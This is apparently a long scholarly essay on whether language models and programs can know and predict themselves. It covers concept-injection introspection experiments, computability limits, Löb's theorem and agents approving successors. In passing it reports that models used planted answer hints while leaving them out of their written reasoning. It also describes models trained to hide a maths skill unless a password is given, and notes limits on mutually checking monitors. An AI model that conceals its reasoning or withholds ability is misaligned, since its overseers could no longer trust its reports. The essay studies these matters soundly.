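A more direct test changes a model's internal state and checks whether its reports change too. Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, calls his version of this test concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models in response to requests such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, roughly represents the concept of bread. He then added a multiple of v to the model's activations, h, while it answered a question:

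h′ = h + αv,

where α is the strength of the injection.

Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Adding the vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread, so naming the concept is weak evidence of introspection. It is less obvious why the vector would make the model report an injected thought. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then identified it correctly.

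Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials with injections at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, a model injected with "ocean" denied detecting any injected thought and added that the ocean was calm. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, so newer models may do better. Among the other models, however, performance did not depend much on capability.

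Imitation of human self-reports can't easily explain these results, because nothing in the training text or the prompt could tell the model which trials had an injection. Lindsey also injected the same concepts during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers, which is evidence that injections don't just make the model more likely to say yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another possible problem, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, where an intervention causes an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through the state the report is about. They think detecting an injection is the strongest existing test against this possibility, because an injected concept such as bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injection.

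Lindsey also found that models sometimes consult their earlier states without being asked to introspect. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the concept "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for saying it. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect. The model therefore seems to have compared the reply with its earlier state, and not just with the text. People in the choice blindness experiments also often accepted choices they hadn't made and made up reasons for them, even though no one had tampered with their memories.

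These conditions are artificial. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

### How models detect an injection

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen and Llama. The models often detected an injection without being able to identify the concept. Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and three quarters of these wrong answers were "apple". Putting the injected word into the conversation beforehand helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. Correct naming also fell sharply when the injection stopped before the model began its answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess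 what it is. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people guess at the causes of their choices.

They also found a stronger bias towards answering yes than Lindsey had. With injections at many of its layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed 29 per cent of the time to feel as though it had hands. At some layers, the models detected injections more often than they gave any of these false answers, so part of the effect seems to be real, though the raw detection rates probably overstate it.

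*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, detects injected concepts. Some of the model's features, which are recurring patterns in its activity, push it to answer "No" by default. The researchers call these features gates. An injection activates very many other features, each of which slightly suppresses the gates. When the researchers held the gates at their normal values during injections, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from trials with an injection into trials without one, the model reported an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. A largely separate process in later layers identifies the injected concept.

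Gemma therefore has something like an anomaly detector that many kinds of disturbance can trigger. This is introspection in a narrow sense, but the model can reliably detect only that something is abnormal.

The same work shows that training both creates and suppresses this ability. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another open model, the ability to tell these trials apart appeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it. But assistants also learn to refuse some requests and, apparently, to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity that controls refusal, Gemma detected far more injections and gave a few false alarms.

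| Model | Injections detected | Detected and correctly named | False alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma 3 27B, weak injections | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
| The same, without the refusal pattern | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |

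Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found similar suppression in a smaller Qwen model. The model denied that there had been an injection, but its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting one. These signs faded in the final layers. The model reported only 0.3 per cent of injections by default, but 39.9 per cent after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Training for acceptable answers had apparently distorted the model's self-reports, in this case by making it deny too much.

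Training can also raise the low detection rates. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa (2026) trained models specifically for this task. In their best result, on concepts left out of the training, the model detected 95.5 per cent of injections and named 71.2 per cent of the concepts, with no false alarms.

### Describing tendencies from training

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe tendencies they acquired through fine-tuning. A model trained to choose risky options called itself risk-seeking when asked about its attitude to lotteries. Another model, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure.

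Song, Hu and Mahowald suggest that a model could do this by association. If its pretraining text already linked unsafe code with talk of dangerous programs, fine-tuning on one might bring out the other. An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), which Lindsey describes, is harder to explain this way. They trained two models to make choices using randomly generated weights, such as how much a flat's size counts against its rent. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. No earlier text could have linked the models with those weights. The models may still have formed a description of the weights during training, as they learned to use them. If so, they were drawing on a self-model and not introspecting a current state.

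*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a way to train models to give such descriptions. The researchers start with one model, M, and make many variants of it. Each variant has a small add-on, Δᵢ, that gives it a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then train a single further add-on, the adapter A, which they attach to each variant in turn. Training adjusts only A, to minimise the total of

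−log P(correct description of behaviour i | M + Δᵢ + A)

over all the variants. Because the researchers know what behaviour they gave each variant, they can train the adapter on true descriptions and not just plausible ones.

Kammerer and Frankish imagined an engineer adding an introspective device to a mind that had none, and the adapter comes close to being such a device. Its results may therefore not be evidence of self-knowledge in the original model, because the adapter may have learned to recognise a behaviour that the model could not detect without it.

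### Evidence on the four objects of self-knowledge

For present states, the best evidence is that models can detect some injections. A single ability that usually fails gives little support to Cappelen and Dever's suggestion that models may already introspect better than people. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, examines a model's ordinary states. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the researchers measured how strongly each pattern of activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. This shows which concepts the model is ready to put into words. They compare these concepts to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning. In their commentary,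 *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that the reportable part lies in a band of intermediate layers. If this picture is right, models can't report most of what they compute, just as people can't report the early stages of vision. But a model that is ready to say "bread" need not have any belief about its own state, so the finding is better evidence of what models could introspect than of whether they do.

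Models know less about the causes of their judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the first answer listed was correct for every example question in a prompt. The models then favoured the first answer to new questions, much as the shoppers favoured the rightmost stockings. When researchers planted hints about the answers, models used them but usually left them out of their written reasoning. The models that reported their own random weights did much better, but their choices depended on a few fixed weights that fine-tuning had taught them over many examples, whereas a hint affects a single answer.

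Models can predict some of their future behaviour, mainly short answers and usually after being trained to do so. They find it harder to predict how they will choose between competing rules. Lindsey reports that Laine and colleagues (2024) described situations in which two rules applied equally well and asked models which one they would follow, and that every model did only slightly better than chance.

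The evidence is more encouraging for models' knowledge of their own reliability. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice answers were reasonably well calibrated when the questions had a suitable format. They could also train models to predict whether they would know an answer, and found some evidence that a model predicted its own knowledge better than a second model with the same training could predict it. Even so, a model may judge its knowledge without examining it. Lindsey and colleagues found that, in one model, the mechanism for recognising familiar people and things appears to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. Such a model could recognise a name and conclude that it knows about the person, but have no accurate facts to retrieve.

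## Why full access to one's own code does not give self-prediction

Language models can't normally read their own weights, the numbers set by training that they run on, and that might explain some of the gaps in their self-knowledge. Access alone would not close all the gaps, because a program can have its complete code and still have no general way to work out what it will do.

### How a program can contain its own code

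It may seem that no program could contain its own complete text. As *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out, a program of the form "print Q" is longer than Q, so it can't print all of itself. The way round this is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

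Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole line again. A quine is a program that prints itself, and it can work in the same way. In the programming language Python, one quine is:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

The text between the quotation marks is data, and the command after it prints that text with %r replaced by a quoted copy of the same text. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, compare this program with a machine that John von Neumann designed on paper in the late 1940s to build copies of itself. Von Neumann's machine follows a blueprint to build the new machine, and also gives it a copy of the blueprint, made without interpreting it.

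Printing is only one of the things a program can do with its own code. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that it can do anything with that code that it could do with any other text. This is his second recursion theorem, which Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states roughly as follows. Let p be any program with two inputs, and let p(q, d) be its output for the inputs q and d. Then there is a program p\* such that, for every d,

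p\*(d) = p(p\*, d).

The program p\* does what p would do with the code of p\* as its first input. If p counts the characters in its first input, p\* outputs its own length. If p checks whether its two inputs are the same, p\* checks whether its one input is its own code.

The proof uses the same trick as the quine. Let s(q, r) be a copy of program q with its first input fixed at r. Write a program t that takes q and d, builds s(q, q), and runs p on the result and d, so that t(q, d) = p(s(q, q), d). Now let p\* be s(t, t). Then

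p\*(d) = t(t, d) = p(s(t, t), d) = p(p\*, d).

Here t corresponds to the quoted text, because p\* both runs it and holds a copy of it as data.

*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) concludes that we can always write a program in terms of its own source. Many real programs can open the file that contains their code, but this theorem shows that they don't need to. Computing with the theorem can be slow, though. Jones describes an experiment in which a program used it to calculate n! (the product of the numbers from 1 to n). The program ran an interpreter on itself through n levels, which took exponential time. The researchers solved the problem by adding to the language a symbol that stands for the text of the running program.

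Another version of the theorem, due to Hartley Rogers, says that for any computable rule f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) stresses that e and f(e) need not have the same text. For example, if we number all programs and let f add one, f never returns the program it was given, but some program still behaves exactly like the next one on the list. The difference between text and behaviour matters for self-knowledge because a program that has its own text may not know what the text will make it do. Valitutti and Trautteur (2017), in *Providing Self-Aware Systems with Reflexivity*, modified an interpreter so that a program can inspect its own code at every step. They also quote the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who described a machine that consults a complete description of itself, presumably without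 understanding it.

### The contrarian program

Suppose an engineer writes a predictor, P, that takes the code of any program for judging delivery plans, together with a plan, and outputs what that program would decide. Using Kleene's theorem, she can then write a program C that runs P on C's own code and does the opposite:

- if P(C, x) is "reject", C approves plan x;
- if P(C, x) is "approve", C rejects plan x.

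If P gives an answer, the answer is wrong. If P runs forever, so does C, and P has failed to predict that. P fails even though it has all of C's code, including the copy of P inside it. A better predictor would also fail, because the engineer could build a new contrarian program around it.

Others may be able to predict C easily. Suppose P stops after a million steps and outputs "reject" by default. Anyone who knows this can tell that C will approve the plan. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) point out that in a case like this even the predictor could know what will happen, but it still couldn't output the right answer, because "approve" would make C reject. The example therefore shows that no prediction can be right if C receives it in time and always acts against it, but it doesn't rule out knowing C's decision, even for C.

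An agent could avoid the problem by keeping its forecast from affecting its decisions, but the forecast would then be of little use to it. If the delivery program predicts that it will wrongly reject a plan, and therefore approves the plan, it makes its own forecast false even though it wasn't designed to contradict its forecasts.

### Halting and other behaviour

Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then stops if H outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if H outputs "stops". Either output would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

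Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what a program computes, except those that all programs have or that none have. Suppose a program D could always tell whether a program would ever approve a route over the closed bridge. Let a be a program that would approve such a route and b one that never would. Kleene's theorem lets us write a program that runs D on its own code, then behaves like b if D answers yes and like a if D answers no, so D is wrong again. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to facts about a program's text, such as its number of lines, which a program can always count.

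These theorems rule out a general method, but they don't prevent an agent from knowing particular things about itself. A program that compares one number with thirty and then stops will stop for every plan. Programmers can guarantee that a program stops by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, although some computations don't fit this form. A checker can also avoid wrong answers if it sometimes answers "don't know". Lloyd (2013) observes in *A Turing test for free will* that one can predict every decision of some agents and some decisions of every agent, but not every decision of every agent.

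Both theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory and no new input has at most 2ⁿ states, so within 2ⁿ steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. An observer could therefore find out whether it stops by watching it for 2ⁿ steps. With just 1,000 bits, though, that could take about 10³⁰¹ steps, and counting them would require another 1,000 bits of memory, which the computer doesn't have.

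### The time it takes to predict oneself

An agent that has to act by a deadline also needs to predict its decision before making it. The obvious method is self-simulation. Suppose a program spends 1,000 steps simulating itself and then 10 steps deciding. The simulation would have to cover all 1,010 steps to reach the decision, but each simulated step takes at least one real step, so it can cover at most 1,000. A longer simulation would only postpone the decision. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code, and then develop that program into a self-improving one, but they have to limit the simulation to a set number of steps.

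Lloyd argues that no cleverer method can always avoid this problem. He gives each program a limit of T steps, which depends on the length of its code and input, and treats a program that hasn't answered by then as having answered no. Suppose a method M could predict, within the same limit, what any program would decide about any input. Then we could write a program g that takes the code of a program, uses M to predict what that program would decide about its own code, and outputs the opposite. Since g would finish in time, M should predict it correctly. But when g is given its own code, it outputs the opposite of what M predicts. A method that always predicts correctly must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting.

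The argument assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the agent's decision process, but it does not assume determinism. Lloyd sums up his result by saying that it is less efficient to simulate yourself than to be yourself, but he proves only that a general method must sometimes be slower. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, which is 500,000,500,000, much faster than a program that adds them one at a time. An agent that computes inefficiently can sometimes predict its own output by finding a faster method.

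An agent can also predict its choices from its record of past choices. Lloyd recalls that at a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the same plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order without having to simulate his brain, and he could have made the same prediction from the same evidence.

It is not known how often such shortcuts exist. Stephen Wolfram suspects that the overall behaviour of human brains is "computationally irreducible", meaning that it has none. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) contrasts irreducible systems with the orbit of a gas planet. An astronomer can predict the orbit without following the planet's molecules, but answering some questions about an irreducible system would require simulating nearly every detail. Wolfram gave no exact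 definition of irreducibility. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, but it is unclear how many functions satisfy it. Krumm and Müller make the related conjecture, which they could not settle, that a successful prediction must usually contain an almost exact copy of whatever matters in the process, however long the predictor takes.

### Measuring oneself from the inside

In these arguments, the predictor has complete information about the agent. A physical agent has to get that information by measuring itself and store the results in some part of itself. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even in a world governed by classical physics, a machine could not fully predict its own future. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments are about information. The machine cannot completely describe its own activity of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about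 itself. His other argument uses Gödel's theorem to construct a mathematical question, and the machine cannot predict whether it will be able to answer it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better machine could refuse to consider such questions and easily predict that it would refuse.

Thomas Breuer made the argument from information more exact in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995). He assumes that the measuring device is part of the system it measures, and that at least two states of the whole system leave the device in the same state. The device gives the same reading for both, so it can't distinguish them. Suppose a machine has 10 bits of memory and uses 4 of them to record its own state. The whole machine has 1,024 possible states but the record has only 16, so on average 64 states share each record. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether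 or not they are deterministic. It doesn't rule out the machine knowing roughly what state it is in, or an outside device measuring that state exactly.

Even a quine, which contains a full description of itself, describes itself correctly only while it is intact. Its data specify the rest of the program. If a fault changes a character in the instructions, the data stay the same and the description becomes wrong. An agent that reads a stored copy of its code therefore learns how it was written, which may not be how it works now.

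Donald MacKay's *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) is about how a prediction affects the person who hears it. Suppose a scientist knows everything about a woman's brain and calculates that she will take the train. If she hears this and believes it, her brain changes, and the calculation may no longer apply. The scientist might allow for that change and find a prediction that will come true if she believes it. But it may not come true if she doesn't, so she would not be mistaken to reject it. MacKay concluded that the same is true of every prediction of her choice, even if her brain is a deterministic machine.

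Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, rejects MacKay's further claim that a prediction can't account for the effect of hearing it, on the grounds that engineers already have methods for dealing with such effects. He seems to be right. If the woman would take the train after hearing "You will take the train", the scientist can say so truthfully. With two options, the scientist has no true prediction to announce only if she would do the opposite of whatever he said. MacKay's main point still holds, since the truth of the announcement may depend on her reaction to it.

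The most general of these results is in Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He represents any device that observes, predicts or remembers by two functions of the whole history of the universe, u. X(u) is how someone has set the device up, including the question it has to answer, and Y(u) is its final answer, yes or no. The device can infer a fact if, for each possible value of that fact, some setting guarantees that it correctly answers whether the fact has that value. No device can infer its own answer in this sense, because both yes and no are wrong answers to the question "Will your answer be no?"

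Wolpert assumes that the device is part of the universe it answers questions about and that it can give either answer. He assumes nothing about the laws of physics or the device's speed, and the result holds even if someone tells the device the right answer in advance. In the 2017 paper he also shows that two devices can't both be infallible about each other if each can be set up independently. Suppose one device, Bob, is asked whether the other, Alice, will answer yes, while Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no. They can't both be right, because Bob would have to say yes exactly when Alice does, and Alice would have to say yes exactly when Bob says no. So an agent can't escape the limit by using two independent monitors to check each other.

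We can learn little from such a general result about the questions an agent is likely to ask. The device fails on a question about its own answer to that question. Wolpert notes that we usually want to know specific things, and that for any one of them there could be a device that infers it.

### When the code is too large to read

Size is a more ordinary obstacle. A language model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A text window of a million tokens holds about 4 megabytes, at roughly four characters per token, so the model can fit only one part in 500,000 of itself into the window at a time. If it took a minute to read each part, it would need almost a year to read them all, and by the end it would have only notes on the earlier parts. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes one character per byte, and the parameters would take up several times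 as much space written out as decimal numbers.

A 4-megabyte summary would fit in the window, but many models would share the same summary, just as many states of Breuer's machine share a record. Compression helps only a little. A quine can be short because one part of its text determines the rest, but the weights of a trained network have no comparable regularity. Engineers can often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 with little loss of performance, but the weights would still take up 500 gigabytes.

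A language model uses its weights to produce every word, so in a sense it already has access to them. But it has them only as instructions, not also as data, like a quine without its quoted text. Zhang and colleagues argue that current language models lack complete access to themselves. They base this claim on how engineers build the models, not on Kleene's theorem. They add that the description a model needs would not have to include a literal copy of every weight.

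If the model can write and run programs, it can also study its weights without reading them. It could search all 2 terabytes for a pattern, or run a copy of itself on ten thousand delivery plans and count the mistakes. This could give it a good self-model, though not privileged access.

### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers think that an agent can't predict its own choice even with unlimited time and memory, because it is the one making the choice. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that while an agent is deciding among acts under its control, it assigns no probabilities to them. Isaac Levi defended the same view, known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

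One argument for the view relies on the link between probabilities and bets. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take the train to work, which is worth $10 to her, or the bus, which is worth $8. Someone offers her a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if she takes the bus. She refuses, because a gain of 40 cents would not make up for the worse journey. If the ticket instead costs $6 and pays $10, the odds are the same, but the gain of $4 makes the bus worth $12 to her, so she buys the ticket and takes the bus. If her bets revealed how likely she thought she was to take the bus, that probability would be below 60 per cent in the first case and above it in the second. Spohn and Levi conclude that she has no such probability. They also argue that it would be useless to her, since she should choose by comparing what the options are worth.

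James Joyce's *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) replies that this argument depends on a flawed account of how to measure belief. A bet can change the belief it is meant to measure, but the agent still had a belief beforehand, just as a cup of water has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it. Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) examines both arguments and suggests that an agent can deliberate and predict its choice at the same time. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) goes further and defends assigning probabilities to one's options while deliberating about them as rational.

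The replies seem stronger than the arguments they answer. The woman's colleagues can think it 90 per cent likely that she will take the train, and she could have thought so too the night before. It would be strange if she had to give up this opinion once she began deciding how to travel. She can also have a probability for her choice even if it doesn't help her choose. But Spohn and Levi are right that she shouldn't choose the train *because* she thinks she probably will.

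Joyce also argues that such predictions are unusual because an agent's beliefs about its own decisions are self-fulfilling. When the woman concludes that she will take the train, her conclusion helps cause her to take it, so she needn't base that conclusion on evidence about her past behaviour. The contrarian program makes every prediction it receives false, whereas a decisive person may make either prediction true by believing it, and so can be right about her choice without having discovered anything about herself.

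Even if Spohn and Levi were right, their claim would apply only to the options an agent is choosing between now. A gambler outside a casino may think there is an 80 per cent chance that she will lose her savings if she goes in. Once inside, she could choose not to bet, but she would be foolish to ignore that risk when deciding whether to enter.

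## Why a consistent reasoner cannot fully vouch for its own reasoning

An agent that can't predict all its decisions may also be unable to prove that its reasoning is sound. Suppose the delivery program now accepts a claim only if it can prove it from fixed axioms. If its proof system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, the program cannot prove that whatever it proves is true. Such a guarantee would let it rely on proofs it has not yet seen, including those that later versions of itself will find.

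### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Let T be a proof system whose axioms a computer could list, and let T ⊢ P mean that T proves P. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and "T has a proof of P" becomes a claim about numbers that T can discuss. Write □P for that claim, and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that

if T is consistent, T does not prove ¬□⊥.

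In words, a consistent system can't prove that it is consistent. Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

if T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true, so it expresses trust in T about P. Löb's theorem implies that T proves this formula only when T already proves P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is ⊥, because "T doesn't prove a contradiction" is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If T proved that formula, it would also prove ⊥ and so be inconsistent.

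Löb's theorem follows from three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T ⊢ P, then T ⊢ □P.
- D2: T ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3: T ⊢ □P → □□P.

D1 holds because T can check any particular proof. D2 means that T knows it can combine proofs, and D3 is positive introspection for provability. The argument also needs a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Such a sentence exists for the same reason that a program can contain its own code. Now suppose that T ⊢ □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

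1. L → (□L → P), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → P)), from 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → P), from 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □P), from 3 by D2.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □P, from 4 and 5.
7. □L → P, from 6 and the assumption □P → P.
8. L, from 7, because L is equivalent to line 7.
9. □L, from 8 by D1.
10. P, from 7 and 9.

The theorem gives no reason to doubt T, which may be sound. A stronger system can prove that T is consistent, for example by taking T's consistency as an axiom, but that system can't prove its own consistency.

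### A reasoner who believes in his own consistency

The logician Raymond Smullyan turned these theorems into stories about people. *Logicians Who Reason About Themselves* (Smullyan, 1986) replaces a system that proves sentences with a reasoner who believes them. His book *Forever Undecided* sets many of the stories on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

Suppose a reasoner believes all the laws of logic and any conclusion he can see follows from his beliefs. Whenever he believes something, he also believes that he believes it. He knows these facts about himself, which correspond to the derivability conditions. He visits the island, accepts its rules, and meets a native who tells him, "You will never believe that I'm a knight."

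If the reasoner also believes himself to be consistent, he can argue as follows. "Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I'll believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight. But I'll also believe that I do believe he is a knight, so I'll be inconsistent. Since I'm consistent, I will never believe he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight."

He now believes that the native is a knight, and he notices that he believes it, so he concludes that the native's statement was false and the native is a knave. The reasoner may have been consistent until he met the native, but his belief in his own consistency has led him to contradict himself. He could avoid the contradiction by doubting the rules of the island. A proof system cannot avoid it this way, because arithmetic already contains a sentence, G, that plays the same role as the native's remark. G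 is equivalent to "G is not provable", and *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses it to prove Gödel's second theorem. A system that could prove its own consistency could use the reasoner's argument to prove G, and no consistent system can do that.

A more modest reasoner can stay consistent, but he will never decide whether the native is a knight or a knave. *Forever Undecided* calls a reasoner stable if he believes p whenever he believes that he believes p. If a stable reasoner concluded that the native was a knave, he would think the remark was false, and so believe that he believed the native was a knight. Because he is stable, he would then also believe the native was a knight, which would make him inconsistent.

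A bystander who is sure that the reasoner is consistent can conclude that the reasoner will never believe the native is a knight, and therefore that the native is one. On this question the bystander knows more than the reasoner, even though both have all the facts and reason equally well. But the bystander would face the same difficulty if another native said the same thing to him.

### Paradoxes of knowledge and belief

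A similar problem arises for knowledge in general, not just for what an agent can prove. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published the Knower paradox in 1960. Let N be the sentence "The agent does not know N".

1. Suppose the agent knows N. Whatever anyone knows is true, so N is true, and the agent does not know N. This is a contradiction.
2. So the agent does not know N. Since N says exactly that, N is true.
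3. The first two steps prove N, using only logic and the principle that whatever the agent knows is true. If the agent knows this principle and can follow the proof, it knows N, which contradicts step 2.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that a related problem arises for belief. Beliefs can be false, so the first step of the paradox can fail. But if an agent believes that its own beliefs are true, it can go through the first two steps for itself, with "believe" in place of "know". It then believes N, believes that it believes N, and so believes that N is false. This creates no contradiction in the world, but it makes the agent's beliefs inconsistent, and logic lets the agent infer anything from them.

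The standard logic of belief, with both positive and negative introspection, implies that an agent believes "if I believe p, then p" for every p. If the agent believes p, it believes this conditional because the conditional follows from p. If it doesn't believe p, negative introspection makes it believe that it doesn't, and the conditional follows trivially. An agent with perfect knowledge of what it believes and doesn't believe therefore trusts its own beliefs, and if it can also form sentences like N, it will believe everything. This is a serious objection to treating both introspection principles as requirements of rationality for any agent that can reason about arithmetic.

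Logicians usually avoid the paradoxes by restricting the language. In N, "know" is a predicate and, like "is long", attaches to the name of a sentence. Hintikka's logic instead uses an operator, which, like "not", attaches to a sentence to make a longer one. The formula Bp contains p, and no formula can be a proper part of itself, so the logic provides no way to construct a sentence equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is not believed.

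This protection limits what an agent can easily express. With only an operator, an agent can express "I believe the bridge is open", but has no simple way to express "Some of what I concluded in March was wrong", which describes sentences without listing them. An agent reviewing its own reliability needs claims of this kind. *Languages with Self Reference II* (1988) also shows that the protection disappears if the language gains other devices for self-reference and for substituting one expression into another.

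Another approach keeps the predicate and restricts what the agent assumes about it. In his thesis *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003), Thomas Bolander looks for ways an agent can safely reason about its own beliefs, without risk of contradicting itself. He represents sentences as points in a graph, with arrows from each sentence to the sentences whose truth it depends on. An arrow leads from "I believe the bridge is open" to "The bridge is open", where the path ends. N has an arrow back to itself, so its path never ends. The agent can avoid the paradoxes if it applies its introspective principles only to sentences from which every path ends.

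The agent can't always tell from a sentence's wording whether it is safe. "I don't believe the sentence on the whiteboard" is safe if the whiteboard has a delivery address on it, but not if that same sentence is written there. A cautious agent would therefore have to exclude some sentences that happen to be safe.

### Approving a successor

These results become a practical problem when an agent wants to replace itself with a better one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it would build a successor with the same standards, which would in turn do the same, like identical tiles repeated across a floor.

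Suppose an agent takes an action a only if its system T proves a → G, where G is the claim that the agent's goal is achieved. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T but thinks faster.

1. The successor will take an act b only if it has a proof of b → G. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. So if the successor takes b, then □(b → G).
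3. To conclude that b will achieve the goal, the agent needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if T already proves b → G.

The agent can therefore approve the successor only if it has its own proof of b → G for every act b that the successor might take. But the agent wants a faster successor because it can't work out all those acts in advance. The new delivery program, for example, will have to evaluate plans that nobody has written yet.

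*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls the general difficulty the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A person who could predict every move of a stronger chess player could play equally well, so an agent has to reason abstractly about a smarter successor. Fallenstein and Soares object that standard expected utility theory doesn't represent this kind of reasoning. They study agents that use proofs because such an agent can prove a general theorem about its successor without listing the successor's actions.

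*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* sums up the result of the 2013 paper: an agent can trust only reasoners whose systems are strictly weaker than its own, if trusting them means proving that their conclusions will be true. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each later system trust the one before it:

Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + (□ₖP → P, for every sentence P),

where □ₖP means that Tₖ proves P. An agent using T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, because it has all the trust it needs as axioms. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The last agent can't approve any successor of this kind. Each generation also loses some theorems, since T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent but T₂ does not. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ would allow more generations, but the decline would be the same. An agent that was supposed to improve itself would have to accept weaker mathematics every time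 it did so.

### Partial remedies and the procrastination paradox

An infinite series of systems, each trusting the next, avoids the problem of having a last member, but it can lead an agent to put off a task forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter on which day. Each day's agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. Today's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that someone will press the button after today, and it does nothing. Tomorrow's agent reasons in the same way, so no agent ever presses the button.

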